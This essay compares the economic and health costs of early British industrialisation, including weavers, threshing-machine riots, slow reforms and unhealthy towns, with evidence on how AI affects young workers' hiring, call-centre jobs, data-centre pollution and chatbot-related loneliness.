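The main reason was a lack of other jobs. Between 1806 and 1820 cotton factories added only 36,000 workers, and they mostly hired women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control than skilled men. Factory owners also agreed not to hire workers who had quit another local employer. Going back to farm work was difficult too, partly because enclosure had left less common land.

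Some weavers also valued their independence. At home they could choose their hours, talk and sing while they worked, and eat together as a family. In a mill they would work fixed hours under constant supervision. The historian E. P. Thompson described weavers resisting the power-loom sheds until poverty left them no choice. Pay figures understate the loss for those who moved, because they also gave up control over their working day.

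Hand-loom weavers probably stayed in the trade more because other jobs were scarce than because they were stubborn. Between 1831 and 1839, cotton factories expanded by nearly 40% and the number of hand-loom weavers fell by 44%. Retirement and death alone can't explain such a fast decline, so many weavers must have left once other jobs were available. By then, someone who had started weaving at 20 in 1805, when pay was at its peak, was over 45.

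### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

Farm labourers faced a similar threat from the threshing machine, which took their winter work. After the harvest, they spent months threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks with a hand-held flail, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain. Farmers also replaced men with women and boys, who could operate it.

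In August 1830, labourers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread to 45 counties. Acting in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing, the rioters destroyed machines, set fires and attacked local officials in more than 3,000 incidents. The government sent in troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added those listed in agricultural surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

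This comparison alone does not show that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils, so parishes on heavy clay had fewer machines for reasons that had little to do with their labourers' anger. Unrest was about equally common on heavy and light soils before 1830, but more common on lighter soils during the Swing riots.

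Caprettini and Voth estimated that one extra threshing machine led to about 6.5 more riots, using only the differences in adoption that came from soil. That seems too high, since the average parish had 0.3 riots, probably because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of these, about one in nine. If each advertised machine stands for about nine real ones, a single machine led to nearer 0.7 more riots, which is still a large effect.

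Having other jobs nearby seems to have reduced the anger. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing centres, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where enclosure had taken away more common land. Both results are correlations, because the soil method was too imprecise to use on smaller groups of parishes.

### Ricardo's change of mind

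David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, at first thought machinery was good for workers. The first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1817) contains no warning that it might harm them, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition and said his opinion had changed considerably. He wrote in a letter the same year that if machines could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

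Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee that heard how little many labourers earned. That August, the weavers' anger helped cause a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, which soldiers broke up. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. The economist John Barton had put a similar argument to Ricardo in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues also read the new chapter less gloomily. They think Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving and eventually raise the demand for labour.

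### When automation raises pay

Acemoglu and Johnson's theory starts from the difference between average productivity and marginal productivity, the extra output from one more worker. Suppose ten workers in a mill produce 100 rolls of cloth a week. New machines raise output to 200 rolls, but output now depends on the machines' speed, so an eleventh worker would add almost nothing. Output per worker has doubled, yet the owner has no reason to hire anyone or raise pay.

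In their account, automation still raises pay if it creates enough demand for labour elsewhere. When a product becomes cheaper, sales may grow so much that companies need more people for the steps they haven't automated, as when cheap yarn created work for weavers. Cheap cloth increased demand for other workers much less, because machines already did the spinning and clothing was only a small part of household budgets.

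A technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines. Railways and heavy industry later created such tasks in design, repair and clerical work. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that these tasks were not widespread until after about 1850. They add that workers must be able to claim a share of the gains, which was hard when few men could vote and the law restricted collective bargaining.

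Crafts offers evidence that new work appeared earlier. Between 1798 and 1846, the number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 253,000 (8.6% of all families) to 649,000 (15.4%). By these figures, the total number of families grew by about 1.3 million, so nearly a third of the increase was in the lower middle class.

The many new jobs may have done little for displaced weavers. Working-class families made up about 61% of the total in both years, so the lower middle class grew without reducing the working class's share. A weaver's son who could read and keep accounts might become a clerk, but a 45-year-old weaver probably could not. Because the figures are for only two separate years, they don't show whether the new jobs appeared in the 1810s, when weavers most needed them, or in the 1840s.

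Other workers near the mills may have gained too. Acemoglu and Johnson cite research that found farm wages rose in the north of England relative to the south between 1770 and 1860. Their claim that little compensated for the weavers' losses is therefore more convincing for the years before 1820 than for the whole period.

### What American payroll records show about AI

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far language models could take on or speed up each occupation's tasks.

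They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Even in the most exposed group, it grew by 4%.

For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

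Employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. This does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap comes from less hiring. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and this rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the others. Base pay did not diverge either. In hand-loom weaving, by contrast, people kept entering the trade while pay collapsed. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries. Freelancers who charge by the word or by the image are closer to the weavers' position, and a study of full-time employees would not include them.

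Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the type of AI use matters by looking at how people used Anthropic's model Claude. Some people hand whole tasks over to it, while others use it to help with work they do themselves. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where they mostly used Claude for help, and where workers over 40 gained slightly. This fits the distinction between automation and technology that makes workers more useful.

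### Did AI cause the gap?

After 2022, interest rates also rose, companies reconsidered remote work, and hiring slowed across the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, then adjusted for differences between occupations. They used firms whose records went back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Growth in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed |
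|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect. Or AI may be best at the kind of written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Comparing occupations cannot show which explanation is right.

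Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations were back at about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just a return to normal. The gap is smaller in national surveys, perhaps because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

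A general hiring slowdown could also explain the gap if it hurts graduates most, because they enter full-time work later and have less experience when the slowdown begins. If so, the gap should be absent from exposed jobs that don't require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in those jobs, which counts against this explanation.

### Studies that find little effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points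 to graduate unemployment, but this broader measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

This result is compatible with the payroll study. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses elsewhere, so total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. An unemployment rate can miss a decline in job quality, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop would not count as unemployed.

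French evidence also suggests that AI is affecting hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that since the end of 2022, companies have cut permanent hires of young people more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively is no different from that at other companies. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect in the United States may likewise be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

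Surveys of workers give a more cheerful picture. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The first two figures represent only about 40 and 75 people. A poll like this is also badly suited to detecting a fall in hiring, because people can't report losing a job that an employer never advertised.

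Together, these studies make it likely that employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. They don't establish how much of that decline AI caused, and they don't support the claim that AI has already reduced employment across the economy.

### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because AI chatbots can answer many routine questions and the industry employs many people in poorer countries. Worldwide employment in call centres has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

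The Philippines, a major centre of the industry, has so far avoided this decline. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people there in 2025 and is still growing, although entry-level openings are a weak point. That figure includes other office and technology services as well as call centres, so growth in those other services could hide a fall in call-centre work.

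AI may even increase demand for some of these workers. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI removes language barriers. Fortune also cites earlier research that found automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. If AI makes Filipino agents easier for foreign customers to understand, companies may move jobs to the Philippines from richer countries. This could explain why the industry is growing there while it shrinks worldwide. But AI that can translate these calls may soon be able to handle them without an agent.

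### Is AI in its yarn phase or its loom phase?

In a yarn phase, AI makes one step of a job cheaper, which raises demand for the people who do the next step. In a loom phase, AI takes over that next step too. An occupation's phase depends on how much of the work still needs people and how much more of the product customers buy when its price falls.

Suppose a call centre employs 100 people and AI lets each of them handle twice as many calls. The centre then needs 150 people if customers make three times as many calls, but only 60 if they make 20% more. In British cotton, demand grew faster than output per worker for a long time. Raw cotton imports grew more than elevenfold between the early 1790s and the early 1830s, from 26 million lb a year to 300 million lb. But even that growth could not save hand weavers' jobs once one boy with power looms could do the work of up to fifteen hand weavers.

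For young workers in occupations where AI takes over whole tasks, the evidence looks more like the loom phase, when machines replaced weavers. For experienced workers, it looks at most like a mild version of the yarn phase, when machine-spun yarn raised demand for weavers. Employment at ages 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the more exposed occupations, but at a similar rate in many less exposed ones. Weavers' pay more than tripled during their boom, whereas the ADP data show no unusual rise in pay for people who work alongside AI. Experienced programmers who check AI's code may be more productive than before, but companies do not yet seem to be bidding up their salaries as merchants once bid up weavers' pay.

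The interval between the phases could also be much shorter this time. At least fifty years passed between the first spinning machines and the wide use of the power loom. Improving one of these machines did little to improve the other, but a language model that gets better at writing code usually gets better at checking it too. Between 2023 and 2024, AI systems went from solving 4.4% of one set of software engineering problems to solving 71.7%. Someone who retrains to supervise AI may therefore have far less time to benefit than someone who took up weaving in 1780.

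A short yarn phase would help because fewer people would have time to enter the trade before demand fell. In Britain, decades of high pay drew in hundreds of thousands of people who then had to compete for less work. Today's fall in hiring could prevent such crowding, because students can see early that an occupation may be shrinking. But it mainly hurts people who have just finished their training.

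### Could one cohort bear the cost for decades?

Modern research on layoffs shows that losing a job can reduce a person's earnings for many years. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied workers in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer before losing their jobs in the 1980s. More than five years later, those who had left struggling firms still earned about 25% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter later followed American men for up to twenty years after mass layoffs. The men lost the equivalent of about 1.4 years of previous earnings if unemployment was low when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was high.

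These losses are much smaller than those of the weavers, whose weekly pay fell by nearly three quarters in 25 years. But most workers in these studies could look for similar work at another company. If AI took over an occupation everywhere at once, its workers would have to start again in a different one, and their losses would probably be larger.

So far, though, AI seems to be affecting people who haven't been hired, and they have no previous salary to lose. The closest evidence concerns people who graduate during a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found that such graduates in Canada at first earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, partly because the graduates moved to better employers. The losses add up to roughly half a year's pay, which is serious, but they don't last a generation.

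In November 2022 the two most exposed groups of occupations provided 57 of every 100 jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample. Growth of 10% would have raised that number to about 63, whereas a fall of 11% leaves about 51. As a rough estimate of how many young people might be affected, the difference is 12 jobs for every 100 that the age group held in 2022, although many of those who missed out on these jobs found other work.

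Whether their losses last depends on hiring. After a recession, companies start recruiting beginners again, and people who missed their first chance can catch up. If AI permanently replaces entry-level work, hiring may not recover, and each new group of graduates would face the same shortage of jobs. Companies would then gradually run out of experienced workers, because nobody would have trained new ones. That would give them a strong reason to hire beginners again, unless AI could by then do the experienced workers' jobs too.

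## Could an AI transition damage health as crowded towns did?

Industrial growth drew people into Victorian towns, where shared smoke and sewage shortened their lives. AI would harm health in the same way only if the growth it brought exposed people to a danger that their pay didn't make up for and that no single employer or household could remove. The danger would have to be large to cause a national welfare dip. In England, the growth of towns probably took one to three years off life expectancy between 1820 and 1870.

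Possible modern counterparts are illness after job loss, pollution from data centres, and loneliness or stress from living and working with AI. Better medicine could offset some or all of the damage.

### Death after job loss

People who lose a long-held job earn less for years afterwards, and they also seem to die younger. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s to death records for 1980 to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates in the year after losing a job were 50 to 100% higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later their annual risk of death was still 10 to 15% higher.

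The smaller, lasting increase probably causes more deaths than the large initial one. If 4 in every 1,000 middle-aged men would normally die in a year, a layoff adds 2 to 4 deaths in the first year. An increase of 10 to 15% adds less than one death a year at first, but it lasts for decades, and the extra deaths become more frequent as the men age and their normal risk rises. The economists' earlier working paper, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, estimated that a worker who lost his job at 40 would lose about 1.5 years of life if the effect never faded.

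Companies might lay off less healthy workers first, which would make job loss look deadlier than it is, but the results held up when Sullivan and von Wachter controlled extensively for this. The men they studied were long-serving workers in an industrial state, who had unusually good jobs to lose. The results may not apply to young graduates whom companies never hired, the group AI seems to be affecting most so far.

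Job loss from AI would resemble crowding in that the technology that makes the economy richer would also destroy jobs, and the people who lost them would not be compensated with higher wages. Competition would also make the harm hard to avoid, since a company that kept its staff out of kindness could lose business to cheaper rivals. But unlike the harm from smoke, some of the harm from job loss may come from lost income, which governments can replace.

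### When a whole area loses work

Competition from imports shows what happens when many people in one place lose work together. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2017) compared American local labour markets that faced different amounts of foreign competition in manufacturing. They separated the effect on industries that mostly employed men from the effect on those that mostly employed women. They found that competition caused a large rise in men's deaths, relative to women's, from drug and alcohol poisoning, HIV/AIDS and homicide.

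Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, studied a change in American trade policy in 2000 that removed the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods. Counties were more exposed to the change if they had more jobs in industries that the threat had protected. According to the American Economic Association's summary, a county more exposed than three quarters of the others had 2 to 3 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year than a county more exposed than only a quarter. The average county's overdose rate in 2000 was 5 per 100,000. Neither earlier trends in death rates nor state laws on opioids and health care explained the difference.

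Critics doubt that these deaths show an overall harm to health. The 2016 version of Pierce and Schott's paper found more suicides in exposed counties but fewer fatal heart attacks. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Trade with China a Factor in Rising Mortality* pointed out that there were 0.42 more suicides per 100,000 people but 2.69 fewer heart-attack deaths, and that Pierce and Schott gave no result for total deaths.

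A count of deaths does not show how young the victims were. If a suicide or an overdose shortens a life by 40 years and a fatal heart attack shortens one by 10, the 2016 figures imply that exposed counties lost about 17 years of life per 100,000 people to suicide and gained about 27 from fewer heart attacks. Including the later estimate of 2 to 3 overdose deaths adds a loss of 80 to 120 years, which makes the overall effect clearly harmful. The result depends heavily on how many of the overdoses were due to lost work.

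Other economists and doctors blame the supply of drugs more than economic decline. The national overdose rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 in 1999 to nearly 22 in 2017, an increase much larger than the gap between more and less exposed counties. Other rich countries also lost factory jobs without an overdose epidemic on this scale. The two explanations are compatible, because lost work may have made cheap opioids deadlier in some places than in others, as crowding did with scarlet fever.

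Another result suggests that automation could have similar effects. Using more than 40 million individual records, Adda and Fawaz found that import competition damaged physical and mental health only in areas with many routine jobs. Each additional billion dollars of imports raised manufacturing workers' risk of death by up to 6%. People in these areas used less health care but went to hospital more often, and the damage persisted.

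### Pollution from data centres

Data centres are the closest modern counterpart to coal-burning mills, because their electricity often comes from burning fuel. Some now have their own power plants. In Southaven, Mississippi, gas turbines supply electricity to SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and helps form fine particles.

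From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines was about 50% higher than in the same months of the two previous years. No other location among the 656 American urban areas compared had such an unusual increase in any year since 2020. The pollution grew as the operator added turbines, and it moved with the wind. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two thirds of them across the state line in Tennessee. Of all the residents, 76% are Black and 27% are poor.

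Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. The figure rises to 8.5 with a newer estimate of how deadly fine particles are. Neither figure includes childhood asthma, ozone or the particles that the turbines emit directly.

Residents aren't compensated for breathing this air and can't clean it themselves, but the operator could install catalytic filters, which remove most nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust. Turbines without them produced 98% of the site's emissions. Over thirty years, fitting filters to new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times their cost. But Mississippi authorized the turbines as temporary equipment, and the filters cost more than the damage they prevent if the turbines stay only briefly or if only damage inside the state counts. Mississippi therefore has little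 financial reason to require them.

The national totals are small next to other air pollution:

| Source of pollution in the United States | Estimated deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 turbines, 2026 | 4 to 9 |
| All data centres, 2025 | up to about 460 |
| All data centres, 2028, if growth is high | 1,300 |
| All data centres, 2030, if companies build every one announced | about 3,800 |
| Coal-fired power plants, average for 1999–2020 | about 21,000 |
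| All outdoor air pollution, 2019 | about 94,000 |

The 2025 figure is converted from a dollar estimate. Muller (2026) estimated in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* that data centres' electricity caused $24.6 billion of damage that year, of which $4.6 billion came from local air pollution and the rest from greenhouse gases. He valued a life at $10 million before adjusting for inflation, so the local damage is equivalent to at most 460 deaths. On the figures Muller used, about 15% of data centres' electricity went to AI, which would make AI's share about 70 deaths.

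The 2028 figure comes from Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, who also expect about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. Their model relies on emissions forecasts that reflect 2018 regulations, so its estimates could be far from correct. They call the national effect modest but uneven, with the cost per household in the worst-affected county about seven times the national average.

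The 2030 figure is deliberately too high, because it assumes that companies build every data centre they had announced by March 2026, and many of these will never open. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, calculated that data centres would then use 2,086 terawatt-hours a year. That is about eight times Muller's figure for 2025, and the table assumes that deaths rise in proportion.

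About 3 million Americans die each year, so even 3,800 extra deaths would raise the death rate by about 0.13%. If the increase were the same at every age, life expectancy would fall by roughly five days. Coal smoke cut life expectancy by about a year and a half in the most polluted Victorian cities.

Location partly explains the difference. Mills needed thousands of workers living within walking distance, so smoke fell on the people industry had attracted. Data centres need few workers, and Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that companies plan to build new ones in areas with about a fifth of the population density of areas without any. They also found no general tendency to choose poorer or less white neighbourhoods, so Southaven is not typical in this respect.

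### Noise, water and electricity bills

Noise affects people near data centres day and night. *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026) cites measurements of low-frequency noise above 60 decibels in nearby communities, most of it from fans and air conditioning. Standard noise measurements give less weight to low-frequency sound because people hear it less well, so a site can meet the legal limit and still disturb its neighbours. Better cooling equipment or more distance from homes would reduce the noise.

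Cooling can also use a lot of water. A data centre that competes for a limited supply is more likely to raise the cost of water or force a town to build new pipes than to spread infection, which was the main danger in Victorian towns.

Higher electricity bills could affect more people than noise or water. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues cite evidence that new data centres raise local electricity prices, though they also bring economic activity. Households can use less power but can't change the price, and the people who pay more are often not the ones who gain work. Higher bills mostly strain budgets, and they endanger health only where people can no longer afford to heat or cool their homes.

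### Loneliness and dependence on chatbots

In surveys, people who use AI for company are consistently lonelier. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers cautioned that lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonely, or something else may cause both.

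Following the same people over time only slightly clarifies whether chatbots lower well-being. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. But heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The second survey also measured both time with others and well-being, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and chatted more. And because 63% of the original users did not take part again, those who remained may not be typical.

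Experiments give better evidence about cause. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to three weeks of either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

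In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They blocked more than thirty assistants in participants' browsers. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

The people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more often and became slightly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The group's working time, mood and general well-being did not change.

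The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, though only 442 people answered that survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can influence how people describe their feelings. The trial is still the best evidence that ordinary use of AI can slightly reduce contact between people. People who start using an AI companion may see little effect in three weeks, but years of asking AI for help may gradually replace small conversations. In the trial, people who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping.

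AI could cause loneliness that a person can't escape by giving up chatbots, much as one household in a crowded town couldn't escape coal smoke by putting out its own fire. If most people asked AI for help instead of each other, someone who stopped using it would still have fewer of those conversations. This collective harm is plausible, but a trial in which only a few hundred scattered people give up AI can't measure it.

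The known effect is too small to suggest a large effect on death rates. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships had stronger links with young people's well-being than online habits did. AI might therefore hurt children more by putting their parents out of work than by talking to them.

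### Close monitoring at work

Employers can use software to time every call, delivery or break, which resembles the supervision that hand-loom weavers disliked in the mills. Ravid and colleagues pooled dozens of studies in 2022 and found that electronic monitoring slightly increased workers' stress and did not improve their performance.

A single worker usually can't refuse monitoring, but an employer can switch it off, and would lose nothing by doing so if it doesn't improve performance. The danger would be greater if better AI made monitoring profitable, for instance by setting a pace that workers could only just sustain. Competition would then push other companies to do the same, and growth could bring injuries and exhaustion that higher pay might not make up for.

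### What AI has done for health so far

Early Victorian medicine could do little about most infections other than smallpox. AI may improve treatment while causing harm elsewhere, and trials have already shown some benefits. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers than those who worked in the usual way, with 44% less reading. Finding more cancers does not always save lives, because some would never have caused harm.

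AI can also help where doctors are scarce. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose software used a language model to check their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. However, their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better afterwards.

These trials show better detection and fewer mistakes, but they have not yet shown longer lives. Even small gains could outweigh the harm from data centre pollution. Preventing one in every 2,300 American deaths would offset the 1,300 deaths that Han and colleagues expect from that pollution in 2028. But the benefits and harms can fall on different people, and earlier cancer detection for a woman in Sweden does not compensate a child with asthma in Memphis.

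### Could national life expectancy fall for decades?

Of these dangers, job loss is the most likely to noticeably lower national life expectancy. Suppose one worker in ten loses a long-held job and each of them loses 1.5 years of life, as in the Pennsylvania estimate. Average life expectancy would then fall by about 0.15 years, or eight weeks. It would fall by a full year only if about two thirds of all workers suffered the same loss.

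Crowded towns did more damage than job loss does because they affected more people and shortened each person's life more. They killed many small children, whereas someone who loses a job at 40 has already lived half of a normal lifespan.

Job loss could do more harm than this calculation suggests if it coincided with another danger. American life expectancy fell three years in a row through 2017, and overdoses were a major reason. Mass job losses could make an overdose epidemic worse, especially where people lose health insurance along with their work. It is possible but unlikely that national life expectancy would stay lower for decades, because that would require widespread job losses, persistently weak income support, and medical progress too slow to make up the difference.

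People who lose their jobs would probably lose a larger share of their pay than of their remaining years. If a 40-year-old man with 38 years left loses 1.5 of them, his remaining life is about 4% shorter, whereas laid-off workers in Pennsylvania lost about a quarter of their pay. Together, these losses would be a lasting welfare dip for him, even if the average American were living longer.

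## Slow institutions: who acted, when, and what it changed

How much people lose when their work disappears depends partly on how quickly governments help them. In early industrial Britain, Parliament usually took 25 to 50 years to go from clear notice of a problem to a remedy that worked. A child who entered a mill or a crowded town at the start of such a delay was an adult, and often middle-aged, by the end.

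### What Parliament did, and when

The first measures weakened workers. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned workers in every trade from joining together to demand higher pay or shorter hours. Many industries already had such bans, but the new Acts let two magistrates convict people without a full trial. According to *Ten labour history anniversaries in 2024* (2023), from the Society for the Study of Labour History, the Acts were used more often as a threat than as a legal tool, and historians disagree about their effect. Parliament repealed them in 1824 after a campaign by the reformer Francis Place, who expected unions to lose their appeal once they were legal. Workers organised openly instead, and in 1825 MPs restored criminal penalties for picketing. Unions gained secure legal protection only in the 1870s.

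The early Factory Acts were poorly enforced. An 1831 Act limited people under 18 in cotton mills to 12 hours a day but provided no inspectors. The 1833 Act covered other textile mills too. It banned work under the age of nine, limited children aged 9 to 13 to 48 hours a week, and created the first factory inspectorate. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* notes that there were four inspectors for 4,000 mills, so employers widely evaded the law.

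Women and teenagers won a ten-hour day in 1847, although Parliament had to pass further Acts to close loopholes. These rules were extended to all factories with 50 or more workers in 1867, according to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*.

Meanwhile, the unemployed lost support. For more than two centuries, parishes had paid relief to the poor out of local taxes. The Poor Law of 1834 was meant to end these payments to people fit to work and offer them a place in a deliberately unpleasant workhouse instead. Spending on relief fell by about a third within three years, just as the power loom was destroying hand-loom weaving. Many northern towns kept paying some relief to people in their homes, so the new system was often less harsh than planned.

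Few of the people these laws affected could vote. After the Reform Act of 1832, the main qualification in towns was occupying a property worth at least £10 a year in rent, or about £13,000 in 2025 money. *How many people could vote in the UK* (Spychal, 2026) calculates that at most 16.6% of the country's adult men were on the register in 1847. The true figure was probably nearer 15%, because some men were registered in several constituencies. Because rents varied, 25% of men qualified as £10 householders in the London borough of Lambeth but only 9% in Stoke. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in towns in 1867, but about 40% of men and all women still had no vote at the 1885 election, according to LSE's *History of General Elections*.

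Schooling came later still. The 1870 Education Act set up local boards to build schools where none existed, and in 1880 attendance became compulsory for children aged five to ten. UK Parliament's *The 1870 Education Act* puts attendance in this age group at 82% in the early 1890s. Many parents could not afford to give up their children's earnings, and most schools could charge fees until 1891.

| Problem | Clear notice | Effective remedy | Delay |
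|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in mills | 1802: first Act on mill apprentices | 1833–47: inspectors, then the ten-hour day | 31–45 years |
| Duties on imported grain | 1815: Corn Laws | 1849: end of the duties, after repeal in 1846 | 34 years |
| Ban on unions | 1799: first Combination Act | 1824: repeal | 25 years, but over 70 to secure rights |
| No vote for most workers | 1819: mass protest in Manchester | 1867: vote for many working men in towns | 48 years |
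| Little schooling | 1833: two hours a day for factory children | 1880: compulsory attendance | 47 years |
| Unhealthy towns | 1842: Edwin Chadwick's report on sanitation | 1870s: heavy investment | about 30 years |

The starting dates are debatable. Measured from the 1820s, when life expectancy stopped rising, the delay in cleaning up towns was about fifty years.

### Why towns refused to build sewers

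Simon Szreter thinks rapid growth always endangers health because it moves people into places that are not ready for them, pollutes the surroundings and sets those who gain against those who lose. He argues that this disruption leads to deprivation, disease and death unless politics responds. In *Health and Wealth*, he argues that British politics failed to respond for over half a century after the Napoleonic Wars, partly because of a reform meant to make town government more democratic.

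The Municipal Reform Act of 1835 took control of towns from small groups of wealthy men and gave it to a wider group of property holders, many of them shopkeepers. These people paid the rates, the local property taxes that would have to fund any improvements. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 households, 2,000 pay rates and vote. Sewers would cost £20,000 and bring £40,000 in benefits, or £4 per household. But each ratepayer would pay £10 for a benefit worth £4, so the voters would reject them.

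Towns also had little power to borrow. Some sold their water supply to private companies in the hope that the companies would expand it.

The Public Health Act of 1848 created a national board and allowed towns to set up their own, but Newcastle University's *Public Health Reforms* describes most of its measures as voluntary, and few towns spent much. The 1875 Act required local authorities to provide water, drainage and sewerage, according to UK Parliament's *Key dates*.

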